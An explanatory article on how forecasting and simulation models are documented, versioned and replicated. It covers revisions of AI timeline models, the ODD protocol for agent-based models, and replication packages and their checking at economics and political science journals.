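# Documentation, versioning and replication standards for simulation and forecasting models

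## What can change when a forecasting model is revised

A forecasting model is a set of equations or rules, nearly always written as a computer program, that turns data and assumptions about the present into predictions. Epidemiologists use such models to estimate how many hospital beds a region will need next month, and economists use them to project growth. Simulation models are closely related and imitate a system, such as a forest or a market, step by step, whether or not they are used for prediction. Authors revise both kinds of model after publication. They correct mistakes, add processes they had left out and use newer data, and these revisions change the published results. A reader who finds the old result in one place and the new one in another needs to know which version of the model produced each and what changed between versions.

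Documentation standards govern how authors describe a model, versioning standards govern how they label its successive versions, and replication standards govern what they share so that others can check the result. Several sciences have developed such rules over the last few decades. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish and revise models too, at a much faster pace.

An AI timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated capability, and a takeoff model estimates how fast AI will improve after that, up to systems far beyond any human expert. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo, released the AI Futures Model, which does both. It starts from a measured trend in what AI systems can do, projects the computing power and research labour that go into them, and adds a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the research and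 so speeds up its own improvement. Such models need frequent revision because new AI systems, and new measurements of them, appear every few months. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes only some of the parameter values as grounded in data, and much of the rest is guesswork. Errors also compound, because a small change in how fast an exponential process accelerates can move the predicted date a long way, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

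### One model, several dates

Modellers rarely know the right value for every adjustable quantity, or parameter, in a model, so they often use Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller gives each parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the computer runs the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from those distributions. The runs produce a spread of answers, which the modeller can summarise as a single date in more than one way.

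In a toy model small enough to work out by hand, a technology arrives after two consecutive delays, the first starting in 2026. The delays are independent, and each lasts 1 year with probability 0.6, 5 years with probability 0.2, or 10 years with probability 0.2.

| Arrival | Delays (in either order) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 and 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2032 | 1 and 5 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
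| 2036 | 5 and 5 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 2037 | 1 and 10 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 2041 | 5 and 10 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 2046 | 10 and 10 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028, with a probability of 0.36. The median is 2032, the first year by which the cumulative probability of arrival is at least 0.5. A Monte Carlo simulation with enough runs would give the same median. In a median-parameter run, a shortcut, the modeller sets every parameter to its own median and runs the model once. Each delay has a median of 1 year, so this run gives 2028.

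All three figures are correct. Each delay is short more often than not, but both are short together only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time, and in the remaining 64% of cases at least one long delay pushes arrival to 2032 or later. The median-parameter run never meets a long delay at all. (That it lands on the mode is an accident of this example.)

The AI Futures Project uses the same three statistics. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that a run with median parameters sometimes differs significantly from the Monte Carlo median, and criticizes several newspapers for comparing the project's earlier most likely year with the new model's median-parameter run. The mode and median also differed for the group's best-known work, AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors,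 recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication that median had moved to 2028, while nearly everyone on the team still thought 2027 was close to the most likely year.

### Five kinds of change, and a sixth outside the model

Suppose the toy model's authors publish a second version with a different median. The cause may lie in any of five places.

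| What changes | In the toy model | Median moves from 2032 to |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | The delays run side by side, so the longer one sets the date | 2031 |
| Code | The program draws one delay and, by mistake, uses it twice | 2028 |
| Parameter setting | The modeller raises the chance of a 1-year delay to 0.75 and splits the rest evenly | 2028 |
| Input data | A corrected record puts the start in 2027 | 2033 |
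| Definition of the forecast event | "Arrival" now means the end of the first delay | 2027 |

A programming error and a change of opinion both give 2028 here, so nobody could tell from the number alone which one produced it. Someone who followed only the median-parameter run would miss the change of opinion, because that run gave 2028 both before and after it.

When the AI Futures Model replaced the model behind AI 2027, the median forecast for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributed most of that shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and said that the remodelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. It would therefore be a mistake to read the later date as news that AI progress had slowed.

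The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, changed both input data and parameter settings. It added new time-horizon measurements from METR, a research nonprofit. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he requires for an Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI can replace an AI company's whole coding staff, from three years of work to one (at an 80% success rate). His median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new measurements helped to justify the faster doubling time, but Kokotajlo lowered his requirement because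 of how impressive he found one new system, Claude Opus 4.6. The update gives only one overall shift for each forecaster, so readers cannot separate the effect of METR's data from that of changed judgement.

The August 2026 revision changed the model in all five places. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two new kinds of evidence: the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI companies. It also added equations for the training run that a company needs before a software improvement takes effect, which make very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland adjusted parameters for "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the code, the AI Futures Project removed an approximation that treated today's pace of progress as if AI contributed nothing to it, which would have made the Automated Coder arrive too soon. The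 update lists this as a minor code change. It is arguably also a change to the equations, since it alters how the model fits its own starting point, and it will often be this hard to separate the two.

The same revision changed what the dates mean. The group's supplementary material had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, while some of the authors had assumed there would be none. From August on, every forecast is conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so even a date that the update left unchanged has a different meaning. The choice of definition can also shift a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

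Filtering a model's simulated runs is a kind of revision that fits the table badly. In November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept the existing model and its parameter distributions but retained only the runs that matched a new estimate. The estimate, derived from a METR report on the company Anthropic, was that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. In the toy model, if 2028 ended without arrival, the modeller would discard the 36% of runs that had predicted arrival by then. The median of the remaining runs would be 2037, five years later than before, although every equation and stated probability would be the same. In effect, the new evidence would have altered the parameter setting without anyone rewriting it. A version record would have to list the filter, because the choice of filter affects the forecast.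 With the 1.7 figure alone, the median for an AI that matches the best human researchers was February 2027; adding a second condition, on the speed-up six months earlier, gave a later date. The filter also kept only a small part of the original distribution. Even under Kokotajlo's setting, the most aggressive of the August settings, the probability of a speed-up of that size by November had been less than 4%.

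The forecaster's own view can also change. A model's output is the figure it returns for a given version and parameter setting, while an all-things-considered forecast is what a person believes after adjusting that output for whatever the model leaves out. The two can differ widely. For the "superhuman coder", a milestone in the AI 2027 model, the output with Lifland's parameters was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he distrusted the model and expected that unknown errors had made its predicted date too early. The AI Futures Project reports that by January 2026 he placed the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the new model did, but placed AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about 1.5 years earlier, because the model omitted the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

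A person's forecast can also change when the model has not, or before any model exists. In December 2022, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the level of top human experts) from 2029 to 2027, more than two years before his group published a timelines model. A reader who sees a forecast change therefore has to check first whether the model changed.

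### Reproduction, replication and robustness

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*, treat replication as reproduction under looser conditions, so a replication may use new data, new code or a new method. This wider sense suits forecasting models because a second team can't collect data on a future year such as 2040, but it can rebuild the model from its description.

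Anyone who reruns the faulty toy program gets a median of 2028 and has reproduced the published result. Someone who writes a new program from the published description gets 2032 and learns that something is wrong. Vilhuber and colleagues, who check the data and code behind economics articles before publication, acknowledge that materials may be reproducible and still wrong, but add that errors are harder to find without reproducible materials. The statistician David Donoho and his colleagues, quoted in Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018), argue that when a rebuilt program disagrees with the original, only a detailed comparison of code and data will explain why. Reproduction therefore helps researchers explain a failed replication. Reproducing a Monte Carlo model's results exactly also requires the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Across repeated sets of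 10,000 runs of the toy model with different seeds, the share for 2028 would mostly fall between 0.35 and 0.37.

"Reproducibility" and "replication" can swap meanings from one field to another. Barba traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his students to leave their work in a state where one command would regenerate the figures. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. A 2009 machine learning workshop paper then reversed the two terms, others followed it, and in 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, adopted the reversed usage for the badges on its articles. The ACM has since switched the terms back. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) records that under the ACM's 2020 wording, replicability requires a different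 team and a different experimental setup. Interpreting an ACM badge therefore requires knowing its date. Some political scientists use "replication" for everything, and economists call the deposited data and code a "replication package" although its purpose is reproduction.

In a robustness check, modellers make a different but defensible choice and see whether the answer holds. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder from time horizons, from programmers' speed-up and from revenue, and got similar dates each time. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is modest evidence, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same people chose the parameters for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and discloses that Lifland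 had seen the results of a simplified version before he set some of his values.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) changes the model's structure, using 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model uses 33. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. Changing the structure is a harder test of a conclusion than changing one input, and the conclusion that very powerful AI could arrive on a "medium" timeline even without full automation of coding does not depend on the larger model's detail. METR compares its median with mid-2031, but that is the AI Futures Model's date for superintelligence under its faster assumptions. The two dates are for different events, so the gap between them does not measure how far the models disagree.

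Outsiders sometimes cannot check the data behind a revision. The METR report behind the November revision relies on evidence from inside Anthropic, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important part as proprietary. An outsider with the forecasters' code could rerun the filter on the figure of 1.7 but could not check whether that figure is right.

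Four questions apply to any revised model. Can a reader tell what the model does in enough detail to rebuild it? Can someone else rerun it and get the published number? Can two people be sure they are discussing the same version? When the result changes, can a reader see why? The answer may be yes to some of these and no to others. For example, a website that always runs the newest version lets anyone rerun the current forecast, but may leave no way to reproduce last year's figure.

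## The ODD protocol for describing agent-based models

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individuals, called agents, that each follow their own rules. The agents can be animals, households or firms. Grimm's *Summary ODD* (2020) includes the example of a model that simulates the tigers of Chitwan National Park. The model divides the park into squares 250 metres wide and advances one month at a time. Each female tiger adds squares to her territory until it holds enough prey for the month. Males ignore prey and compete to overlap the territories of up to six females. The number of tigers and the layout of their territories result from what the individual tigers do, rather than being written into the program.

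Ecologists can also describe a population with an equation, and a reader who has the equation and its parameter values can rebuild that model completely. For the tigers, equations would cover only part of the program. An equation could give the amount of prey a female needs, but a programmer would still have to know in what order the females claim land, because two may want the same square. Early agent-based modelers had no agreed place for such details and often left some out, so readers could not rebuild the models, as Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) recall in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*.

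The ecological modeller Volker Grimm and a large group of colleagues published the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol in 2006 to standardize descriptions of agent-based models. An ODD description is written in plain language, with equations and short algorithms where they help, and does not depend on any programming language. Formal specifications are shorter, but untrained readers find them cryptic, and many people who build agent-based models are experts on forests or cities with little background in simulation.

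By 2010 more than 50 publications had used the format, and the group drew on them for a first update. The template that came with it was brief and behind a journal's paywall, and few people used it. Under the 2020 update, authors begin by naming the real-world patterns that the model should reproduce, and they can give reasons for their choices under every heading. The group also added checklists and advice on summaries, very large models and new versions of old ones. By then the purpose of ODD had also widened, because having to describe every part of a model led modellers to rethink its design.

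### The seven elements

The 2020 version has seven elements. In *ODD Guidance and Checklists*, Grimm (2020) tells authors to include all seven in the given order and encourages them to copy the wording of the checklists, so that readers know where to look.

Under "Purpose and patterns", authors state the question that the model should answer. Grimm considers it too vague to write that a model will "explore" or "study" a system, because readers could not judge whether it had succeeded. Key terms also need definitions. For example, a model that predicts a town's "vulnerability to flooding" might be about drownings, travel delays or damaged property. The patterns are observations used to test whether the model is realistic enough for its purpose. For the tigers, they include mortality, age structure and how long females hold their territories. Grimm and colleagues also want authors to report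 patterns that the model failed to reproduce, because listing only the successes would resemble writing a hypothesis after seeing the results.

The second element, "Entities, state variables and scales", lists the kinds of things in the model, the variables that describe each thing's current condition, and what a time step and a grid square represent in reality. Many authors confuse state variables with parameters. Grimm suggests a test: state variables are the minimum one would have to save in order to stop the program and restart it later in exactly the same state. A tiger's age is a state variable, while a constant in an equation for prey growth is a parameter.

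Under "Process overview and scheduling", authors list which entities act in each time step, in what order, and when each state variable changes. In a trout model that Grimm also summarises, the largest fish chooses its place in the stream first and the smaller ones choose after it. If a programmer let the fish choose in random order, the model would be different even though its equations were the same. Authors must also say whether a shared quantity, such as the food in a square, changes as soon as one agent eats or only after all of them have acted. In Grimm's experience, flow charts alone are rarely enough to specify these details.

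Element 4, "Design concepts", covers eleven ideas: basic principles, emergence, adaptation, objectives, learning, prediction, sensing, interaction, stochasticity, collectives and observation. Authors explain, for instance, what the agents know about their surroundings (sensing) and where the program uses random numbers (stochasticity). The most important entry, emergence, separates results that arise from the agents' decisions from those the modeller imposed. If a model of a society draws each person's age at marriage from recorded marriage rates, its marriage rates will match the real ones, but the match is no evidence that the model is right. According to Grimm, a programmer does not need this element to replicate the model; it is there to show readers how the developers thought about the design.

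"Initialization" describes the model's state before the first step, including how many agents exist, where they are and what values their variables have. Modelers also state whether every run starts the same way, since otherwise a reader can't tell whether two scenarios differ in their rules or only in their starting point.

In ODD, "input data" means only outside information that affects the model while it runs, such as the daily water temperatures and flows in the trout model. Parameter values and starting conditions belong elsewhere, even if the program reads them from a file. If a model has no input data, modelers say so, so that readers don't wonder whether they forgot.

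The last element, "Submodels", contains the full equations and algorithms for every process that the overview only named, and each parameter's value and source. Grimm suggests that authors check their written description by using it to rebuild the main submodels in a spreadsheet and comparing the results with the program's.

### Summaries, reasons and links to code

A full ODD description of a typical agent-based model takes five to ten pages, and those of complex models run to more than 30 or 40. These descriptions often go in a journal's online supplement, where reviewers may read them less carefully. Grimm and colleagues therefore recommend including a summary ODD in the article itself. Modelers write the full description first, then condense its first three elements into a short narrative and add only the design concepts and submodels that readers need to follow the results. They italicize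 ODD's keywords so that readers can find the matching passages in the full description. The summary cannot replace the full description; the one for the tiger model, for example, mentions that males compete for females according to age and rank, but a programmer would still need the rule that decides who wins.

For submodels that each need ten or more pages, the group proposes a "nested ODD", which gives each submodel its own, slightly reduced ODD description.

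The 2006 version did not specify whether authors should explain their design choices. The 2020 version gives each element an optional subsection where authors can explain them, for example by stating whether a parameter value came from published measurements or from calibration, which means adjusting the value until the output fits known data. Longer justifications can go into a TRACE document, a companion format that records how modellers developed, tested and used a model.

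Many modellers regard a model's code as its only reliable description. Grimm and colleagues accept that code is often the least ambiguous description, but point out that it can be at least as hard to understand as prose and that its behaviour may depend on software libraries, the operating system or the hardware. They advise modellers to use the same variable names in the text and the program, to mark in the code which part of the ODD description each passage implements, and to state the versions of outside software. BEEHAVE, a model of honeybee colonies, has its description and code in a single file, with hyperlinks from one to the other. Replication packages in economics centre on data and code, whereas in ODD the text comes first and the code is an addition. Most journals did not require the code in 2020.

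The protocol also lets modellers describe a revised model in a "delta-ODD", which covers only the elements that have changed since the previous version. This is quick to write and makes the changes easy to see, but it works only if readers can get the original description. Grimm and colleagues often found that the original was unavailable or that a journal wanted a complete text. In those cases, they recommend copying the old description, crediting its authors, and setting new and deleted passages in different fonts or colours. Because copying raises copyright questions, they also suggest licensing the description itself, as programmers do with software.

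### When two simulations agree

Anyone who rebuilds a model needs a standard for deciding whether the copy matches the original. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) describes three such standards. Two models are numerically identical if they return exactly the same numbers, which nobody should expect when the models use random draws. They are distributionally equivalent if statistical tests cannot distinguish their distributions of results. They are relationally equivalent, the weakest standard, if the same relationships hold within each model's results, for example that a quantity falls as the population grows.

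The group tried this on two existing models. In Robert Axelrod's model of culture, villages on a square grid copy cultural traits from their neighbours, more often from those who already resemble them. A run ends when every pair of neighbours has either all traits in common or none, and the result is the number of distinct cultural regions that remain. Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, is a much larger simulation whose agents also move, eat, trade and fight. Epstein and Axtell switched off these other behaviours and gave Sugarscape Axelrod's rule for copying traits. They worked from a draft of his article and chose not to use his code, but they had to meet with him to clear up ambiguities.

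Eleven of the twelve comparisons passed the statistical tests. On a grid of 20 by 20 villages, however, Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 regions and the adapted Sugarscape with 9.23.

The team traced the gap to a difference they had noticed but thought too small to remove. Sugarscape goes through all agents in random order before any of them acts again, whereas Axelrod's program picks an agent at random from the full set each time. In 400 such picks from 400 agents, about 37% of agents are never picked, another 37% are picked once and 26% more than once, but the team had assumed that most would act once per round. When the team gave Sugarscape Axelrod's method, the gap disappeared.

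Even the failed comparison met the relational standard. Axelrod's most surprising finding was that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger, and in both programs the 20 by 20 grid had fewer regions than the 10 by 10 grid. Axtell and colleagues acknowledge that a copy passes the distributional standard more easily when researchers make fewer runs, because differences are harder to detect. In one comparison with ten runs per model, averages of 3.2 and 5.3 regions passed as equivalent.

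Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, describe a replication that began during a conference talk. In 2003 Axelrod presented a model of how ethnocentrism might evolve, which he had written with Ross Hammond. Agents of four colours live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each has one rule for treating its own colour and another for treating the others, and an ethnocentric agent helps only its own. An agent has a basic 12% chance of reproducing in each period; giving help lowers the chance by one percentage point and receiving help raises it by three. Uri Wilensky programmed his own version while Axelrod was still speaking. The talk had not made clear when an agent's chance of reproducing was reset to 12%, for instance at the start of each time step or only after a birth, so Wilensky had to ask Axelrod by email. In an ODD description, the timing of the reset would belong under "Process overview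 and scheduling".

Even with the answers, Wilensky's version did not match the original. Over ten runs of each model, agents cooperated in 79.7% of interactions in Wilensky's version and 74.2% in the original. The share of agents with the ethnocentric strategy was 69.1% in Wilensky's version and 76.3% in the original. Both differences were statistically significant. The broad finding held, since ethnocentric agents were a large majority in both versions even though only one of the four possible strategies is ethnocentric.

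William Rand investigated the discrepancy and first suspected the way neighbours interact. In the original, agents take turns to decide whether to help, while in Wilensky's version both neighbours decide at once. Rand changed the rebuilt model to take turns, but its results stayed the same. He and Wilensky then proved that the two procedures always give agents the same chances of reproduction by the end of the interaction stage. Rand next found that the comparison itself was faulty. A graduate student of Axelrod's had added the original's output measures to Wilensky's program and, relying on variable names, had mistaken counts of agents with a given strategy for counts of interactions.

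Axtell's team had dismissed a difference that turned out to matter, and Rand pursued one that had no effect. If experienced modellers misjudge this even when they can question the original model's author, we can hardly expect authors to know which details they can safely leave out of an article. This is a good argument for a format that requires them to write down everything. The student's error also qualifies Grimm's claim that nobody needs the "Design concepts" element to replicate a model. Authors use that element to explain, under "observation", how they collect results from the program, so someone without it could rebuild the agents perfectly and still compare the wrong numbers.

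### Use and criticism

By November 2019 Google Scholar listed 2,258 citations of the 2006 article on ODD and 1,783 of the 2010 update. The US Geological Survey's record of the 2020 article by Grimm and colleagues now lists 650. These figures overstate careful use, because authors can cite a format without following it properly. They also leave out the many modellers who ignore ODD. When Grimm and colleagues searched Scopus for agent-based papers in January 2019, they found that the proportion citing ODD had changed little overall since 2011 and had grown significantly only in the life sciences. Rebuilding models was even less common, and *Replicating complex agent based models, a formidable task* (Donkin, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) described it as rare.

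The most common complaint about ODD is that its descriptions are too long. Grimm and colleagues answer that they look long mainly because earlier descriptions were incomplete, and that an algorithm takes more words to describe than an equation. They concede that ODD's hierarchical structure causes some repetition. A summary ODD shortens the article, but modelers still have to write the full version, and some decide that it is not worth the effort because few people will read it.

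Incomplete use is the more serious problem because it defeats the protocol's purpose. Grimm and colleagues have read many ODD descriptions that lack the detail a programmer would need. They attribute this to modellers describing the idea of the model in their heads, which is always simpler than the program. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." The new checklists should help with forgotten items, but they will not help an author who is wrong about what the program does. The spreadsheet test is more promising for that problem.

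Critics from the natural sciences have also called ODD too wordy to be precise, while some social scientists find that its separate headings break up the story that connects a model's parts. The group answers the first objection by linking the text to the code, and the second by letting a summary begin with a free-form narrative.

An ODD description can also stop matching the code when programmers correct one but not the other. Grimm and colleagues tell modellers to update the description whenever programming exposes a mistake or an ambiguity. They considered whether software could generate part of the code from an ODD text, but in 2020 they knew of no active effort to build such a tool. They also had reservations about the idea, because writing for human readers forces modellers to understand their own model, and writing for a machine might not. For now, somebody has to check that the text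 matches the code. Links between the two make this check easier but don't show whether anyone has done it.

The case for ODD rests largely on argument and its designers' experience. Grimm and colleagues report no trial in which programmers tried to rebuild the same models from ODD descriptions and from ordinary ones, so it is unknown how much ODD improves their success rate.

### A trend model in seven elements

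Grimm and colleagues believe that ODD could describe any simulation model, and other researchers have used it for models that consist entirely of differential equations. The table uses ODD to describe a small forecasting model that extends a trend in AI time horizons until it reaches a threshold. All the values are invented, and the model is far simpler than the AI Futures Model.

| Element | Entry |
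|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and patterns | To predict when AI systems will first complete tasks of 160 skilled-human hours at a 50% success rate. The model should reproduce the exponential growth in past measurements. |
| 2. Entities, state variables and scales | One entity, the best AI system, with one state variable, its time horizon in hours. One step is one month, and a run covers up to ten years. The model has no spatial dimension. |
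| 3. Process overview and scheduling | Each month the horizon grows. The program then compares it with 160 hours and, if the horizon is at least that long, records the month and stops. |
| 4. Design concepts | Basic principle: the exponential trend continues. Stochasticity: the doubling time is random. Observation: the month of crossing in each of 10,000 runs, reported as the first month by which half the runs have crossed. |
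| 5. Initialization | On 1 January 2026 the horizon is 5 hours. The program draws a doubling time of 4 or 12 months, with equal probability, and keeps it for the whole run. |
| 6. Input data | None. No outside information enters during a run. |
| 7. Submodels | Growth: multiply the horizon by 2^(1/d), where d is the doubling time in months. |

The horizon has to double five times to get from 5 hours to 160. Half the runs therefore cross the threshold after 20 months, in August 2027, and the other half after 60 months, in December 2030.

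The words "keeps it for the whole run" make clear that the model draws the doubling time only once per run. Without them, a programmer could reasonably read "sample the doubling time from 4 or 12 months with equal probability" as a new draw every month. Fast and slow months would then largely cancel out, and about 97% of runs would cross the threshold during 2028, when the original model has no crossings.

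The entry for input data could mislead a reader who takes the term in its everyday sense. A real model of this kind would rely mainly on past measurements of AI systems, but in ODD these belong under elements 5 and 7 because they would set the starting horizon and the doubling time. ODD covers only the model itself. Grimm and colleagues considered adding rules for describing simulation experiments but decided that these needed a separate standard. A forecaster who publishes results for several parameter settings would therefore have to record separately which setting produced which date.

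"Design concepts" is the element that does not fit. Grimm and colleagues say that emergence, adaptation, objectives, learning, prediction, sensing and collectives are specific to agent-based models, and interaction is meaningless with only one entity. "Prediction" is easy to misread, because in ODD it means how agents foresee their own future, not the forecast the model produces. Of the three remaining concepts, observation is the most useful for a forecast, because it covers which statistic a date represents. Here the probability of having crossed reaches one half in August 2027, but the average crossing time of 40 months corresponds to April 2029, when no run crosses.

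## Replication packages at economics journals

A programmer can rebuild a model from a good ODD description, but checking whether the authors' own program produced the published number requires that program and its data. In economics, authors deposit both in a replication package. A typical economics article uses data to estimate how much one thing affects another, such as how much a pension rule changes the age at which people retire. Few of the articles with packages present forecasts, but the journals' rules also cover simulations, and researchers have now rerun enough packages to judge how well the rules work.

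### From data on request to checks before acceptance

Economists who wanted to rerun a published analysis once had to ask its authors for the data. In the 1980s William Dewald, Jerry Thursby and Richard Anderson spent two years collecting data and programs from authors in the Journal of Money, Credit and Banking. They reported in 1986 that unintended errors in published articles were commonplace.

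In 2004, the American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes eight journals, began requiring authors to supply their materials. Vilhuber and colleagues call this highly innovative for its time, but say it made packages easier to get without necessarily making them work. Andrew Chang and Phillip Li tried to replicate about sixty papers from thirteen journals and reported in 2015 that at least half had failed. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2024) gives success rates between 14% and 43% for three such studies, including Chang and Li's, though each study defined success differently.

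Some journals also did not enforce their rules. Abel Brodeur, who leads the Institute for Replication, checked 75 articles published in the Journal of Development Economics in 2022. The journal required authors to share their data, but 47 of the articles had no package or only promised one on request. Brodeur wrote to those authors and got seven more packages, according to the supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026). Some authors had never heard of the policy. Others had sent their files to the journal and were surprised that it had not posted them.

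In 2018 the American Economic Association (AEA) appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first Data Editor, and in 2019 his staff began rerunning authors' code before the AEA's journals gave a paper final acceptance. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (2019) allowed its journals to publish a paper only if the authors had clearly documented their data and code and others could access them.

### What authors must deposit

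The American Economic Association's current *Data and Code Availability Policy* dates from February 2026 and applies to any paper with empirical work, simulations or experiments. The AEA has matched its rules to the Data and Code Availability Standard (DCAS), which several economics journals share. The table gives the main requirements. The last column shows how they would apply to the small trend model from the previous section if its authors had estimated the starting horizon and the doubling times from real measurements.

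| Part | What the AEA requires | For the trend model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The original data, or a permanent link to the exact extract in a trusted archive | Past measurements of time horizons |
| Analysis data | The cleaned data that enter the calculation, unless others can rebuild them with reasonable time and resources | The best system's horizon at each date |
| Cleaning code | Every program that turns raw data into analysis data, even if the raw data are secret | A script that picks out the best systems |
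| Analysis code | The programs for estimation, simulation, model solution and figures | The program that does the 10,000 runs and finds the median |
| README | Data sources, software versions, hardware, running time, instructions, and a list of which program makes which result | "Run the main script to get the date in the abstract" |
| Deposit | A trusted public archive, with a licence that lets others use the files for replication | The archived files |

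An economics package starts with the past measurements, which ODD does not count as input data, and the code that processed them. A checker can therefore see how the modellers arrived at a doubling time and how the model used it.

Authors must also explain how a stranger could get the data, including the likely cost and waiting time, even when the package already contains them. The American Economic Association (AEA) generally does not accept data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets them. It strongly encourages a master script, a single program that runs all the others in the right order. On AEA forms, authors state whether their master script creates every table, figure and number in the text without manual work.

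The American Economic Association's *Previous Data and Code Availability Policy* (2020) required READMEs to follow a template that the data editors of several social science journals had written together. The AEA now only recommends the template. About ten such data editors still meet every month and issue joint guidance, so an author who moves a paper from one of their journals to another should not have to start again.

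### One paper through the check

In July 2019, the economist Arthur Seibold sent the American Economic Review a study of why so many Germans retire exactly at the normal retirement age. The editor requested changes in November, received them in April 2020 and conditionally accepted the paper in June. Seibold submitted his replication package in August, and in October the Data Editor asked him to revise it.

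Vilhuber and colleagues describe what happens to a package between those two dates. It goes to a laboratory at Cornell University, where undergraduates do most of the checking. The next available student takes the package and first reads the paper, the README and the file list without running anything. The student looks for missing programs and checks whether the authors have described every data source well enough for someone else to obtain it. This can take a long time because some papers combine dozens of sources.

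After a preliminary report, the student and the supervisors decide whether the laboratory has the necessary data, software and computing power, and whether the program will finish in a reasonable time. If the student lacks the skills, someone more experienced takes over. The student then follows the authors' instructions as closely as possible. Some packages run with a single command, while others contain dozens of programs that someone has to watch and require manual steps such as copying numbers into a table. Authors often forget to list the add-on software that their code needs, and surprisingly often they leave out a significant part of the code.

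The student compares the results with those in the manuscript and writes a report on every step, including any repairs. More experienced students and then the Data Editor review the report before it goes to the authors. A typical case stays with the student for 10 to 14 days.

Most authors have to improve something in their package. If important tables or figures were not reproduced correctly, the revised package is checked again, by the same student where possible. The Labor Dynamics Institute, which houses the laboratory, calls the first report a "contract" in its manual for these second checks, meaning that authors who make the requested changes have met their obligations.

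The laboratory has handled about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, an average of 1.6 per manuscript, according to the AEA Data Editor's latest, undated count. These figures include short conference papers, which get only a cursory review. Most papers need no more than two rounds of review. The laboratory now takes on about 400 articles a year and has employed 201 undergraduates. The AEA pays for the undergraduates, but the Data Editor expects the AEA to cut his budget.

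### Do the packages now work?

Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested 110 articles from 12 leading journals, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, nearly all of them published in 2022. All 12 require authors to share data and code, and nine had a data editor in 2023. Most of the replication teams began at "replication games", one-day events where small groups of researchers pick a recent paper from a shortlist in their subfield. They then kept working on the paper for an average of 13 days.

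The teams reproduced the published results of about 85% of the studies. They repaired broken file paths and added missing software, and did not count these faults as failures. In the other 15%, data or code was incomplete, or the code crashed or gave inconsistent results. Only about 30% of the packages contained both the raw data and the cleaning code, so in most cases the teams could confirm only the last stage of the calculation. Brodeur and colleagues warn that their figure may be an upper bound for the two fields, because they chose journals with strong rules and their sample overrepresents studies with public data.

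The 85% figure is not evidence that the rules caused the improvement, since every paper came from a journal that had them. Brodeur and colleagues provide indirect evidence from 1,150 papers published between 2014 and 2023. The share with a package rose from 59% to about 90%, and at journals that appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment. Packages were about 19 percentage points more common at journals with a data editor than at those without, and complete cleaning code was about 26 points more common. But these comparisons do not adjust for other differences between the journals, and editors who appointed a data editor may already have been stricter about data.

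Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, compared papers from before and after a change of rules. They drew 384 papers, eight per year from each of three leading political science journals for 2010 to 2025. The language model Claude handled decisions such as what to do when a program failed, while fixed code did all the calculations. A paper counted as fully reproducible only if every coefficient (an estimated size of an effect) in its main regression tables matched after rounding. Xu and Yang found that the share of fully reproducible papers, weighted by the number of papers each journal published, rose from 29.6% before the new rules to 79.8% afterwards.

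| Journal | First year counted as "after" | Checks before publication | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Journal of Political Science | 2015 | From 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| American Political Science Review | 2016 | From about 2021 | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| Journal of Politics | 2015 | From about 2021 | 20.6% | 81.2% |

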